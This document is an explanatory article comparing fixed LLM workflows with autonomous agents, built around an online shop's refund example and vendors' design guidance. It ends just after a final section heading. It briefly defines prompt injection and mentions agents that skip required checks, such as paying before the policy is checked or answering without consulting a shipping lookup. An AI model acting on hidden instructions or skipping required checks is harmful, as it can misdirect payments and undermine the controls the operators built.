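# Fixed workflows and autonomous agents: choosing who controls the steps of an AI system

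## What separates a fixed workflow from an autonomous agent

Developers who build software on a large language model must decide early what controls the order of the steps. In a fixed workflow, they write the order into code, and the program calls the model at set points without letting it choose what comes next. In an autonomous agent, they give the model a goal and functions it can call, and the model chooses each step as it goes. Customer service systems, coding assistants and research tools use both designs, often in combination. The choice affects how well anyone can predict, test and secure what the system does.

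### Calls, tools and control flow

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text that plausibly follows from it. One such exchange is a call. The model doesn't remember earlier calls, so if a call depends on the previous one, the surrounding software has to send the earlier text again. The model can only produce text, so it can't open a database or move money by itself.

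To act, a model needs tools. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a database lookup or a payment, that the model or the code can call. The developer describes the available tools in the text that the model receives. To call one, the model writes a request that names the tool and supplies the inputs. The surrounding software, which developers often call the harness, then runs the function and includes the result in the next call to the model. Software therefore executes every action in both fixed workflows and autonomous agents, but they differ in whether the code or the model chooses the action.

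Control flow is the set of rules that determine which step a program runs next. A rule might run two steps in order, ask a manager if a sum is above 100 euros, or repeat a step until a list is empty. In ordinary software, a person writes all of these rules before the program runs. A program that includes a language model can also use the model's output to choose the next step.

*Building effective agents*, a guide that Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang wrote for the AI company Anthropic in December 2024, gives widely cited definitions of workflows and agents. It calls both "agentic systems". Workflows are "systems where LLMs and tools are orchestrated through predefined code paths". Agents are systems in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage".

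In practice, these definitions depend on who picks the next step and who decides that the work is finished. Code written in advance makes both decisions in a fixed workflow, while in an autonomous agent the model makes them in a loop. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* (April 2025) gives similar criteria, saying that an agent's model manages the execution of the task and recognises when it is complete. *What are agents?*, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and related software, illustrates an agent with a short program in which the two decisions appear on separate lines. One line prompts the model to decide whether to continue, and the next prompts it for an action, which the program runs and adds to the record that the model reads in the following round.

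### A refund request, built both ways

Suppose a customer asks an online shop for her money back because her kettle arrived with a cracked lid. The shop refunds damaged goods in full if the customer reports the damage within 30 days of delivery. Its system has four tools, which search the orders, fetch the refund policy, pay out a refund and send the customer a message.

As a fixed workflow, the system has five steps: classify the request, look up the order, check the policy, set the amount, and write the reply. A model call handles the first step, because customers word their complaints in many ways, and another handles the last. In between, code finds the order, compares the dates with the 30-day limit, takes the price from the order, and pays it out. The model may do its two steps well or badly, but it cannot change which steps follow. The run ends once the reply is sent, whether or not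 the customer is happy with it.

As an autonomous agent, the system consists of a model with the same four tools and the goal "resolve this request". In each turn, the model picks an action, the action runs, and the result comes back. The agent will probably search for the order, check the policy, make the payment and send a message, which is roughly the same path as before. But suppose the customer mentions that she bought two kettles this month and isn't sure which order this one belongs to. The workflow has no step for that unless somebody foresaw it. The agent can search both orders, write to her with a question, and continue when she answers. However, the design also doesn't require the agent to check the policy before it pays. The run ends when the model stops calling tools. In OpenAI's software kit, the loop ends when the model either responds without a tool call or calls a special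 tool that delivers the final output.

### Cases that are harder to sort

In a router, a model reads the incoming message and chooses a branch, such as refunds, general questions or technical support, which the program then follows. The model picks the next step only once, from a list the developer wrote, and each branch runs in its coded order. Anthropic classes routing as a workflow, which seems right. *Workflow vs. Agent*, a post on Hugging Face, offers a test: if someone could list every branch and every stopping condition before the run, the system follows a script, however many branches it has. Still, a small change can turn a router into an agent. A post from Quarkus, a Java framework, builds one routing system both ways, with a model sending each query to a suitable expert. In the workflow version, the application code handles the routing and a query can reach only one expert. In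 the agent version, the model can consult several experts about the same query.

An orchestrator is the code or model that assigns steps to other model calls, and a model in that role can also devise the steps. If a customer complains about three orders in one message, it might set up three investigations, hand each to a separate model call and merge the findings, though no programmer specified those three subtasks. Anthropic's 2024 guide classes this pattern as a workflow, although it says the orchestrator determines the subtasks from the input. The company's later writing tends to group it with agents instead. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes Anthropic's Research feature as a set of agents running on Claude, the company's model. *Building Effective AI Agents*, a longer guide for businesses, discusses orchestrators under multi-agent systems and calls workflows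 "predefined and static".

Here it helps more to ask who decides when the job is done than who chooses the steps. If the orchestrator plans once and the program runs the plan and stops, the model has in effect written a small workflow for this one request. If the orchestrator can read the results and order more work, the model decides when the job is done, and the system is an agent for most purposes. *Workflow vs. Agent* draws about the same boundary, based on whether the plan can change while it runs.

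The two answers classify a write-and-review loop differently. One model call drafts the reply about the kettle, another reviews it, and the pair repeat until the reviewer passes the draft. Code fixes the order of the steps, but the reviewing model decides when to stop, so the number of rounds isn't known in advance. Anthropic calls this a workflow, while on Hugging Face's scale of agency it is a "multi-step agent" because the model's output controls iteration. Both readings are defensible. Treating it as a fixed workflow makes more sense for the refund desk, since a reviewer that can only answer "again" or "enough" can't call another tool or pay out a different sum. With a cap of, say, five rounds, code would also limit how long the loop can run.

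An agent can also look like a workflow. OpenAI recommends turning an organisation's standard operating procedures (SOPs), its written instructions for routine tasks, into step-by-step instructions for the model. The shop could put all five refund steps into the agent's prompt. A capable model might well follow them in order on most runs, and the trace, the recorded sequence of model calls, tool calls and results, could look just like the workflow's.

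However, an agent with the full procedure in its prompt is still autonomous, because the model picks every step and the prompt only influences its choices. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) notes that when free-form prompting alone organises the work, the main agent may loop, skip a required step, or act before checking a precondition. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) attributes the difference between rules in a prompt and rules in code to sampling. A model draws its output from a range of likely continuations, so a rule in the prompt holds only as often as the draws happen to follow it, whereas a rule in code never goes to the model.

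### Control by degrees

Given cases like these, Hugging Face describes agency as a continuous spectrum rather than a yes-or-no label, based on how much the model's output influences the program. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) adapts that scale and adds a column for who is in control at each level. The table below follows the paper's version and adds the refund desk as an example.

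| Level | What the system controls | What people still control | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing in the program's flow | The whole flow | The model words the reply |
| Router | When a function runs | How functions work | The model sorts messages into branches |
| Tool call | How a function runs | What functions the system carries out | The model fills in the order number for a search |
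| Multi-step agent | Which function runs, when and how | What functions exist | The model works through the request in turns |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, including new code | Nothing | The model writes and runs its own payment routine |

The autonomous agent in the refund example is in the fourth row. Mitchell and colleagues reserve "fully autonomous" for systems that write and execute their own code beyond predefined constraints, which is a much stronger condition than choosing among four tools.

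Developers can also vary how much of a method they give an agent. *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination* (2026) defines a range of agent types. At one end, agents see only the task and the required output and must devise a procedure themselves. Further along, they receive descriptions of useful functions but no instructions for combining them. At the far end, they run a finished Python algorithm without a language model.

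Assigning one level to a whole system can mislead, because control often differs between its parts. The shop might script the simple refunds and pass anything odd to an agent, one of the hybrids in *Workflow vs. Agent*. Or it might let an agent run the conversation and give it the entire five-step refund as one tool. The agent then chooses whether and when to start a refund, and code controls everything from there to the payment. It works better to ask the two questions about each part separately.

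The model and the surrounding code nearly always share some control over when an agent stops. Anthropic and OpenAI both mention a maximum number of turns as a common way to end an agent's run. When people say that an agent decides for itself when to stop, they usually mean within a limit that code enforces.

Whether a human must approve a system's actions is a separate question from who chooses its steps, although the word "autonomy" often blurs the two. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines autonomy as how independently an agent acts without human intervention, so an agent that often pauses for approval has little autonomy. By that measure, a refund agent that must ask a clerk before every payment has low autonomy even though it chooses all its own steps, while a fixed workflow can issue refunds with no human involved. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*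 (2026), which studied public templates for the automation tool n8n, shows how a small change can remove human control. A template that stores the model's email as a draft leaves a person in control, while a nearly identical template sends the email directly.

### Plans, scripts and policies

*Agentic Software Engineering* (Hassan, Li and colleagues, 2025) separates agency, which is carrying out a given plan, from autonomy, which is forming the plan. In its terms, the five-step refund system is a "workflow agent", which has high agency but follows a human developer's plan. The system that works out its own route to "resolve this request" has high autonomy. This distinction agrees with the two questions in the clear cases. It also helps classify the orchestrator that plans once, because it shows that the model does the planning even if it doesn't control the execution. However, the paper uses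 "agent" for both designs, and it earlier defines autonomy as the capacity to formulate *goals*. By that stricter definition, even the refund system that plans its own route has no autonomy, because the shop set its goal.

*Workflow vs. Agent* contrasts a script with a policy, and asks who controls the next action at runtime. Loops do not matter on this view, since a script can loop as well. (*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* does use the loop as its dividing line: an agent gathers context, acts and observes the outcome, over and over. A write-and-review loop shows why looping alone is a poor test.)

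The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition. Let *h* be the history of every observation, action and reward so far. A policy π assigns a probability π(*a* | *h*) to each action *a* that the agent could take next. After the order search at the refund desk, an agent's policy might put most of the probability on fetching the policy document, some on writing to the customer and a little on paying the refund straight away.

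A script also fits this notation, as a policy that gives probability 1 to a single action for each history and 0 to the rest. The mathematics alone therefore doesn't separate the two designs. They differ in where π comes from. A developer writes the script's policy, and another developer can read it. For an LLM agent, Li and colleagues identify π with the model's internal parameters, which training sets. A developer mostly learns what the agent will do by running it.

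### What gets sold as an agent

Commercial use of the word "agent" is less careful. Anthropic reports that some of its customers use it for fully autonomous systems and others for prescriptive ones that follow predefined workflows. Mitchell and colleagues found it applied to systems ranging from single-step ones that answer a prompt to multi-step customer support. Willison (2025), a software developer, recalls in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* that he collected 211 definitions on Twitter and sorted them into 13 groups with a model's help. He has since settled on defining an agent as a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

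OpenAI alone has published several definitions of an agent. Its practical guide excludes any application that does not use the model to control the execution of the task. *Building agents*, its tutorial for developers, requires only instructions, guardrails and access to tools for acting on the user's behalf, so the five-step refund workflow would qualify. The company's press material of October 2025, which Willison added to his collection, describes a system that can work independently on the user's behalf but does not specify who chooses the steps. The practical guide also uses "workflow" for any sequence of steps toward a goal, whoever chooses them, so its agents perform workflows.

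Many products sold as agents are therefore fixed workflows by the definitions above, though it is hard to tell how many from the label alone. One product can even be both. Kharrat and van Leuken, product managers at Salesforce, describe six levels of control in Agentforce, the company's product for building business agents. At the first level, the model is free to choose actions based on the conversation. At the sixth, the customer's developers can hard-code identity checks, if/else branches and forced transitions that the system must follow whatever the user types. One shop could let the model decide when to pay a refund, while another shop using the same "agent" could leave that decision to code.

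## What AI developers advised and on what grounds

Schluntz and Zhang distinguished workflows from agents to tell developers when to use each. OpenAI and Google Cloud have since published their own guidance, and Anthropic has revised its advice several times, reversing it on one important point. None of this guidance comes with much published data.

### Anthropic's order of preference in 2024

Schluntz and Zhang advise developers to look for "the simplest solution possible" and to add complexity only when they need it. A developer first tries a single call to the model and improves it with a few worked examples and with retrieval, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. They write that this is usually enough for many applications, which then don't need an agentic system. If it isn't enough and the task is well defined, they recommend a workflow. They recommend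 agents for cases that need flexibility and decisions by the model "at scale".

At the online shop, a single model call with the returns policy in the prompt is enough to tell a customer how long she has to return a kettle. A refund for a cracked lid takes several steps, but they are the same every time, so a workflow will do. An agent might be worth building for complaints that combine several orders, a lost parcel and a disputed charge, because nobody can predict which steps such a complaint will require.

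The argument for this order is mostly economic. Workflows and agents are slower and more expensive than a single call but often give better results, so the developer has to decide whether the improvement justifies the extra time and money. Workflows offer "predictability and consistency". Splitting a task into a chain of calls takes longer but makes each call easier, which can raise accuracy. Schluntz and Zhang advise developers to measure results throughout and to add complexity "only when it demonstrably improves outcomes".

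What they mean by "simple" is less clear. They note that agents are often straightforward to build. The refund agent needs a loop, a prompt and four tools, while the workflow needs code for every step and every exception the shop wants to handle, so the agent may well be simpler when measured in lines of code. But its behaviour is more complex, because it can take many more paths and nobody knows beforehand how long a run will last. The 2024 order makes sense if "simple" refers to behaviour. Anthropic's later guidance leans toward the meaning based on the amount of code, which helps explain how the company could keep its slogan and change its advice.

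### Conditions and warnings

Schluntz and Zhang recommend agents only for open-ended problems, where a developer can't predict the number of steps or write a fixed path into code. Their clearest example is programming, where the number of files to edit and the edits each file needs depend on the change being made.

They also say that the developer must have "some level of trust" in the model's decisions, since the model may run for many turns, and they consider agents ideal for "trusted environments", a phrase they don't define. It could mean that only trusted people and documents supply the text the model reads, or that a mistake can't do much damage. A coding agent that works on a copy of a company's own software fits both readings fairly well. An agent that handles refunds doesn't fit either, because strangers write the messages it reads and one of its tools pays out money.

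They warn that autonomy brings higher costs and the risk of compounding error, in which each additional fallible step lowers the chance of overall success. They don't quantify either. Errors can also compound in a fixed chain of model calls, but there the developer knows where the steps are and can add a check between any two of them.

To limit these risks, they recommend extensive tests in a sandbox, an isolated setting where a wrong action does no outside harm. They also recommend guardrails, which are checks on what the system takes in, puts out or does. At each step, the agent should get "ground truth" from its surroundings, such as the result of a tool call, so that it doesn't judge its progress only by its own account. It can pause for human feedback at checkpoints or when it gets stuck.

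### The evidence behind the 2024 guide

The advice draws on a year of work with "dozens of teams" and on agents that Anthropic built itself. Schluntz and Zhang do not report how many teams chose each design, how they judged success, or what went wrong in the projects that failed. Such experience can still be valuable, particularly in a field as young as this one was in 2024. But outsiders can't check it, and it comes from teams that had chosen to work with one model company.

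Their main empirical claim also concerns a different choice, whether to use a framework, which is a ready-made software kit for assembling agentic systems. They report that the most successful teams used simple patterns instead of complex frameworks. Frameworks can hide the prompts and responses, which makes faults harder to find, and make it tempting to add parts that the task doesn't need. They say that wrong assumptions about a framework's inner workings are a common source of customer error. These are good reasons for developers to understand their own code, but they don't show that workflows did better than agents, because developers can build either one with or without a framework.

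The most specific evidence comes from Anthropic's work on the tools for an agent it built for SWE-bench, a test that uses real software problems. The team spent more time on these tools than on the agent's overall prompt. After the model moved to another folder, it kept making mistakes with relative file paths, which give a file's location starting from the current folder. The team changed the tool to require full paths, and the model then used it flawlessly. So developers can sometimes remove a class of errors by redesigning a tool, while leaving the model in charge of the steps.

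Willison called the guide outstanding and praised it for defining its terms clearly and using them consistently. Those do seem to be its strengths, but its evidence about which design works better is only the considered opinion of two well-placed engineers.

In an appendix, Schluntz and Zhang recommend agents for coding and customer support, two areas that combine conversation with action, have clear criteria for success, provide feedback and allow human oversight. Coding is the easier case to accept because automated tests show whether a change works, and the agent can use the results to try again. They still want a person to review the code, since passing tests doesn't guarantee that a change suits the wider system.

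The guide uses customer support as an example of both designs. Its routing example sends refund requests and technical questions down separate coded paths, while its appendix calls support "a natural fit" for more open-ended agents. The two passages are compatible if an agent runs the conversation and code carries out the refund. The statement that refunds "can be handled programmatically" may refer to this arrangement, but the guide doesn't say so explicitly.

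Schluntz and Zhang recommend sandboxes, guardrails, human checkpoints and trusted environments, all of which would limit harm, but they rank the designs by cost, speed, accuracy and ease of debugging. They do not discuss irreversible payments or prompt injection, in which a model wrongly obeys an instruction hidden in the material it reads. If agents became cheap and accurate enough, their main argument would no longer support choosing a workflow, even for a task in which one rare error would be very serious. Someone who wants a fixed workflow for safety needs a separate argument based on what the fixed path makes impossible.

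### What OpenAI and Google Cloud recommend

OpenAI starts from a different comparison in its practical guide of 2025. It sets agents against conventional automation, in which programmers write every rule, and recommends them where such automation has struggled. It gives three criteria:

- The work involves complex decisions, with nuance and exceptions, such as approving refunds.
- The existing rules have become so intricate that updating them is costly or error-prone, as in security reviews of suppliers.
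- The work relies heavily on unstructured data, such as the documents and conversations behind a home insurance claim.

OpenAI advises that "a deterministic solution may suffice" if a task doesn't clearly meet these criteria. A deterministic program follows fixed rules, so the same input always leads to the same result.

These criteria identify tasks that need a language model well, but they are much weaker as reasons for letting the model choose the steps. OpenAI illustrates them with payment fraud, where a rules engine works through a checklist while an agent weighs the context like an experienced investigator. But a fixed workflow could collect the payment history in code and have a model assess it in a single call. It could handle the insurance claim in much the same way. OpenAI says little about when a developer should prefer such a system, the option that Anthropic placed in the middle.

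OpenAI gives refund approval as an example of work for an agent, but by Anthropic's 2024 test, a shop with a simple 30-day rule should write the steps into code. Perhaps OpenAI had more difficult refunds in mind, in which staff make exceptions for loyal customers or unusual circumstances. Even then, deciding on an exception is only one step, and the other steps could stay fixed.

OpenAI also objects to frameworks, which it calls declarative, that require developers to lay out every branch, loop and condition as a graph before the system runs. It accepts that graphs are visually clear, but says they become cumbersome as the work grows more dynamic and often require developers to learn a specialised language. Its own software kit lets developers write the logic in ordinary code as they go.

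This argument is about programmers' convenience, and OpenAI makes it in favour of its own product. Ordinary code can fix a path as firmly as a graph can, so the objection to graphs does not apply to fixed workflows in general. The argument also leaves out people other than the programmer, such as an auditor or a security team, who may want to see every possible route before anyone switches the system on. For them, drawing the branches is worth the effort.

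Both companies advise developers to build up gradually, but OpenAI starts with an agent. It recommends getting as much as possible out of one agent before adding others, and building the first prototype with the most capable model before trying smaller ones. OpenAI is also more specific than Anthropic about limiting individual actions. It advises developers to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk, based on whether it can change anything, whether the change is reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is involved. A high rating can make the system pause for a check.

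Google Cloud's *Choose a design pattern for your agentic AI system*, last reviewed in May 2026, is closer to Anthropic's original order. Google Cloud asks developers to consider first whether predefined steps can complete the task and whether a model needs to direct the work at all. It suggests looking at non-agentic solutions for predictable work, or anything a single model call can do, because of cost. It treats high-stakes decisions and safety-critical operations as reasons to involve a person. It advises developers who want an agent but are new to building them to start with a single agent.

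Google Cloud is more open than Schluntz and Zhang about the drawbacks of a fixed path. Running specialised agents in a set order can be faster and cheaper than having a model direct them, because no model call is needed to choose the next step. However, the sequence can't easily skip a step that a particular case doesn't need, and if that step is slow, it may cancel out the time saved.

In one passage Google Cloud overstates the need for agents. It claims that a non-agentic support system can't look up an order's status in a database because it can't use tools autonomously. The refund workflow does this kind of lookup, with code making the call. A developer who believed the claim would build an unnecessary agent.

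### How Anthropic changed its starting point

The 2024 guide is still online, with light edits. In the April 2025 version, Anthropic suggested routing easy questions to Claude 3.5 Haiku and hard ones to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to optimise cost and speed. In the current version, Anthropic names Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gives the aim as best performance. The order of preference is the same, so a developer who also reads Anthropic's newer guidance will find two answers about where to start.

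Anthropic's longer guide for businesses already shows the change. It cites the 2024 guide in support of beginning with "single-purpose agents that do one thing well", although the 2024 guide advised beginning with simple prompts. The longer guide also describes how an online shop's system might grow from a single agent that answers customers. The shop later adds routing, then specialised agents, then coordination between them, whereas the 2024 guide listed routing among the things to try before an agent.

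Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (March 2026) explicitly advises developers to try the whole process as a single agent first, with the steps written into its prompt, and to split it into a workflow only if the agent can't handle it reliably. This reverses the 2024 order, in which developers turned to an agent when simpler designs fell short.

Some of this is a change of vocabulary. One of the March examples is writing marketing copy and then translating it. That task needs no tools, so trying it "as a single agent" amounts to trying one prompt, as Schluntz and Zhang would have advised. The advice does change for the refund desk. An agent with the five steps in its prompt can still pay before it checks the policy, and under the new advice, the shop would try that design before writing the path into code. The March post also leaves out the 2024 conditions about trust and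 trusted environments, the warning about compounding errors and the call for sandboxed tests.

In October 2026 Anthropic went further and encouraged customers to consolidate systems they had already built. *Building agents: When to fold subagents into your main agent loop*, by Diane Sarkis, recommends that many large organisations move their routers, planners and specialised subagents into one main agent. A subagent is an agent that works under a coordinator and has its own tools, instructions and context window (the text a model can take in at once). Sarkis finds that companies often give each team its own subagent, so the system ends up with the same structure as the organisation chart.

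Most of her advice is about how many agents to use, not whether code or a model should choose the steps, but some of the structures she wants to remove are fixed workflows or parts of them. She describes a common kind of proposal with a classifier for the customer's intent, a fixed multi-step pipeline, separate branches for recommendations and an orchestrator on top. She reports that the usual feedback is that the model no longer needs most of this structure, and that one clear prompt, four or five simple data tools and firm guardrails on the output would cover most of the use case.

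Schluntz and Zhang recommended routing because tuning one prompt for a certain kind of request can make it worse at others. Sarkis addresses the same problem with skills, which are packages of instructions. The agent sees a short description of each skill and opens the full text only if the conversation calls for it, so a chat about delivery times needn't include the refund rules. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* adds that instructions loaded in advance use up the model's limited attention even when they are rarely relevant. With skills, the agent decides which instructions apply and can revise that choice mid-conversation, but it can also fail to open a skill it needs.

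Sarkis gives further reasons in Anthropic's *エージェントの構築* (2026), the Japanese edition of her post. Handoffs between agents lose detail, overlapping subagents multiply without a clear owner, and teams add contradictory sentences to a shared prompt. Each team tests its own part, but nobody is responsible for the tests as a whole. An agent that has seen the result of every earlier step can also connect those results better than one that receives summaries. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's claim, made in 2024 and repeated in March 2026, that models often do better on complex tasks when each consideration gets a separate call. Each claim may be true of different tasks, but Anthropic hasn't published a comparison that would show which ones.

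### Better and cheaper models as the reason

Anthropic's main explanation for the change is that the models have improved. AI Central's *The Agentic Runtime* summarises an April 2026 engineering post in which Anthropic argued that the software around a model is built on assumptions about what the model can't do by itself, and that these assumptions go out of date. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared the limit of its context window, so Anthropic's engineers had the software clear the context. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this, so the resets became useless. Sarkis likewise reports that Anthropic cut the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, by more than 80 percent for its more advanced models.

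These examples make it plausible that developers keep scaffolding longer than they need it, but they are weaker evidence about fixed workflows. If a shop coded the policy check because the model used to forget it, a better model could make the code unnecessary. If the shop coded it because it wants a guarantee, though, improving the model's average performance won't provide one.

In Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (November 2026), William Hu addresses two old reservations about agents, trust and cost. He describes agents that run indefinitely, wake when an event arrives and act without direct supervision. He writes that the latest models are better at understanding what users want and at knowing when to check in with them, but he gives no measurements of this. On cost, he reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cost 78 percent less per solved task than Opus 5 on one benchmark of long coding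 tasks, and 40 percent less on typical workloads. If those figures held generally, a long task that used to cost ten times as much as a typical one would now cost a little under four times as much. That weakens the 2024 argument from cost but doesn't remove it, and the figures come from the company that sells the models.

The case for folding subagents into a single agent has a similar weakness. Sarkis reports that, in comparisons across several enterprise deployments, a single agent with skills frequently beat both a team of subagents and one giant prompt on quality, and was often cheaper and faster. She names no customers and gives few numbers, though one customer found the single agent about twice as fast. Patrick Cornelißen points out in a German trade article, *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), that her post also advertises Anthropic's migration tools. Anthropic also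 has a broader interest, because it has sold hosting for agents since April 2026 (Help Net Security, *Claude Managed Agents bring execution and control to AI agent workflows*, 2026).

Cornelißen finds some outside support in tests by the evaluation company Vals AI, in which teams of agents produced hardly better results at much higher cost. Because the tests compared agents only with other agents, they support using fewer agents but don't show whether a model's choices should replace a coded path.

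In the October post itself, Cornelißen describes a support agent that became faster after its subagents were merged into it, but one procedure broke. When a customer asked about a delivery date, the main agent answered by itself instead of checking with the shipping specialist. A workflow with a coded lookup would have fetched the date every time.

### What Anthropic kept

The rule to start simply and measure before adding anything has stayed through every revision, and Sarkis also applies it to removing things. By Cornelißen's account, she wants teams to build their tests first, starting with about ten model tasks for which they know what a good outcome is. They should then merge the subagents one at a time and check which individual tasks have different results, since an unchanged average can hide a new failure. They should also run each task several times. In one of her examples, a fault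 appeared in only one of two runs.

Anthropic also still recommends subagents for certain work. In a June 2025 passage quoted by Willison, the company said they suit broad research because each can explore a different direction in its own context window and pass on only what matters. Sarkis keeps that exception for parallel tasks, and adds cases where a single agent's performance measurably suffers because its context is too full, or where it keeps choosing the wrong tools. Less than three weeks after her post, Anthropic's *Articles* page listed a piece about 1,000 agents that had together reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to the longer guide, multi-agent systems use roughly 10 to 15 times as many tokens (the small units of text by which providers charge) as a single agent. Expense, which in 2024 was an argument against agents in general, is now mainly an argument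 against teams of agents.

In the longer guide, Anthropic also still recommends fixed sequences for regulated work, such as approval chains and compliance checks, because they leave a clear audit trail and let a developer map the whole process and estimate its cost beforehand. For work that needs tight control, such as financial transactions, it suggests starting with either a sequential workflow or a single agent, and considers a single agent with clear criteria far easier to audit than several models deciding together. That is probably right, but it doesn't settle how a single agent compares with a workflow. Neither does the March test of whether one agent can handle the task effectively. A bank might find that an agent reaches the right decision on every loan in its tests, and still need the fixed sequence to show a regulator that each application went through the same checks.

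## Building a task with more or less freedom for the model

Developers have more designs to choose from than the workflows and single agents that Anthropic's advice has shifted between. Anthropic's 2024 guide describes five workflow patterns, and researchers have since described several designs that give the model more choice than a workflow but less than an agent. The designs below run roughly from the least freedom to the most, though a developer can make almost any of them stricter or looser by changing which tools the model can call.

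### A chain with a gate

The five-step refund workflow uses prompt chaining, in which each step works on the output of earlier steps. The developer can add a gate between two steps, which is a check that lets the run continue, sends it back or stops it. In the pseudocode below, `ask_model` stands for one model call.

```
function refund_workflow(message, customer):
    request = ask_model("Name the type of request and the product", message)
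    orders = search_orders(customer, request.product)
    order = first(orders)

    # Gate: only a clear case goes on to payment
    if request.type != "damaged goods"
       or count(orders) != 1
       or days_since(order.delivered) > 30:
        return hand_to_person(message, orders)

    pay_refund(order, order.price)
    reply = ask_model("Confirm a refund of " + order.price, message)
    send_message(customer, reply)
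```

The model decides what type of request this is, which product the customer means and how to word the reply. The developer wrote everything else. If the customer bought two kettles this month, the search returns two orders and the gate sends her case to a person.

The model can't call the payment tool, but its answer still affects the payment. Suppose a customer dropped the kettle himself and the model labels his message "damaged goods". The order is recent and only one order matches, so the shop pays. The delivery date is reliable because it comes from the shop's records, but the gate checks only that the label has the value required for payment, not that it is true. Gates therefore work best on facts that code can look up.

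Chains also fail when the developer forgets a condition. This code doesn't check whether the shop has already refunded the order, so every customer who writes twice will get two refunds until somebody edits the code.

### Routing and parallel calls

With a router in front of the chain, the developer can give each branch its own prompt and tools, so the technical support branch doesn't need a payment tool. The model only labels the message, and Anthropic notes that an accurate traditional classifier can do this too.

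Messages that belong in two branches cause the most trouble. "The lid is cracked, can I glue it?" might go to technical support, where the model gives sound advice about glue but never mentions a refund. Each part did what the developer intended, so no error appears in the logs. An extra branch that sends unclear messages to a person would catch some of these cases. The router could also return two labels and let code run both branches.

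Parallel calls work on the same request at the same time, and code combines their results. In one version, which Anthropic calls sectioning, the developer gives each call a different part of the work. One call could extract the product and the fault while another screens the message for abuse. According to Anthropic, screening in a separate call tends to work better than having one call both respond and screen.

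In voting, several calls do the same job. Suppose the shop asks for a photo, and three calls each judge whether the crack happened in transit. If each call has probability *p* of being wrong, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. When *p* is 10 percent, the majority is wrong 2.8 percent of the time.

The shop could instead pay only when all three calls accept the claim. It would then pay 0.1 percent of false claims, but 27 percent of genuine claims would fail the vote (1 − 0.9³ = 0.271). The threshold determines which mistake the shop makes more often. Voting will probably help less than this in practice, because three calls to the same model receive the same blurred photo and may well make the same mistake. Different prompts can make their errors less alike.

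Parallel calls can also return contradictory answers. In its March 2026 post, Anthropic advises developers to decide how to combine the answers before building the calls. They might take the majority answer, average the confidence scores or use the answer from the most specialised call. Anthropic also warns against running calls in parallel when one needs another's result. At the refund desk, the call that writes the reply must wait until the shop has decided whether to give a refund.

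### Orchestrators and reviewers

With an orchestrator, the model divides the work itself, as in the earlier example of a message about three orders. The developer writes the prompts, gives the worker calls their tools, and writes the code that starts those calls and collects their findings.

This pattern tends to fail when the orchestrator divides the work. The orchestrator might miss the third order or give two workers overlapping tasks. If both workers can call the payment tool, the shop may refund the same kettle twice. Workers also receive only the information the orchestrator passes on. If the customer wrote that all three items arrived in one soaked box and the orchestrator leaves that out, each worker receives a description of an isolated defect. The developer can prevent the double refund by giving workers only the search tools and issuing refunds in code afterwards, with a check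 for repeated order numbers.

Anthropic calls the write-and-review loop an evaluator-optimizer and gives two signs that it will be worthwhile: drafts improve noticeably when a person comments on them, and a model can provide such comments. A letter refusing a refund meets both conditions, since its tone matters and a reviewer can say what is wrong with it. Code should check that the letter states the right amount, because it can compare two numbers without error. Anthropic also recommends deterministic tools over a reviewing model wherever such tools exist.

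These loops often run too long, with the reviewer finding small faults and the writer fixing them long after the quality has stopped improving. A cap on the number of rounds limits the expense, but the developer then has to decide what happens to a draft that never passed. At the refund desk, a clerk should probably read it, because the rejection may have been justified.

### Code that calls the model only for judgement

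In a chain, the developer sets the whole sequence of steps in advance. *LLM-as-Code* proposes keeping loops and branches in ordinary code while letting the sequence develop during the run. The developer writes each model call as a function with specified inputs and a specified return type, containing only a description of the task. At runtime, the software turns the description into a prompt, calls the model and converts the response into the return type. The rest of the program can then loop over the result or branch on it, as it would with the result of any other function.

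The paper's example is a program that fetches eight web pages, summarises each one and writes a report. A model that runs this loop itself may fetch the first page twice, leave out the fifth or stop early. A three-line loop in code visits every page exactly once and calls the model only for the summaries. However, the code doesn't guarantee that the summaries are correct.

At the refund desk, the main program would look much like the chain above until the search finds two kettles. The code could then call a function named `identify_order` instead of handing the case to a person. Inside this function, the model chooses each step, either searching the orders or asking the customer a question. It may take at most six steps and must return an order number or "unknown". But the function has no payment tool, and code enforces the step limit and checks afterwards that the order belongs to this customer.

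In *LLM-as-Code*, the model's answers can determine which function runs next and how many further calls it makes. This seems inconsistent with the paper's claim that the model "cannot alter the program's execution path". More accurately, the model can choose only among the paths that the code permits, and the developer decides how restrictive those are. A function that gives the model every tool and allows up to 500 steps would effectively be an agent.

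The design also changes what the model reads. Each call receives the full context of the functions that led to it, plus short summaries of finished calls. When the model writes the reply about the kettle, it sees "order 4417, delivered 12 days ago" instead of the six steps that found the order. Prompts therefore grow with the depth of the nested calls rather than the number of steps. But a summary can leave out something that matters later. If the customer mentioned during the order lookup that she would prefer a replacement, and the function returns only an order number, the shop will refund her instead of replacing the kettle.

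According to the paper, the popular framework LangGraph comes closest to this design in its implementation. In LangGraph, though, the developer declares all the steps and their connections before the run, and every step reads and writes one shared record. The paper also acknowledges that exploratory work with no known structure may go better with a model in charge.

### A procedure released one step at a time

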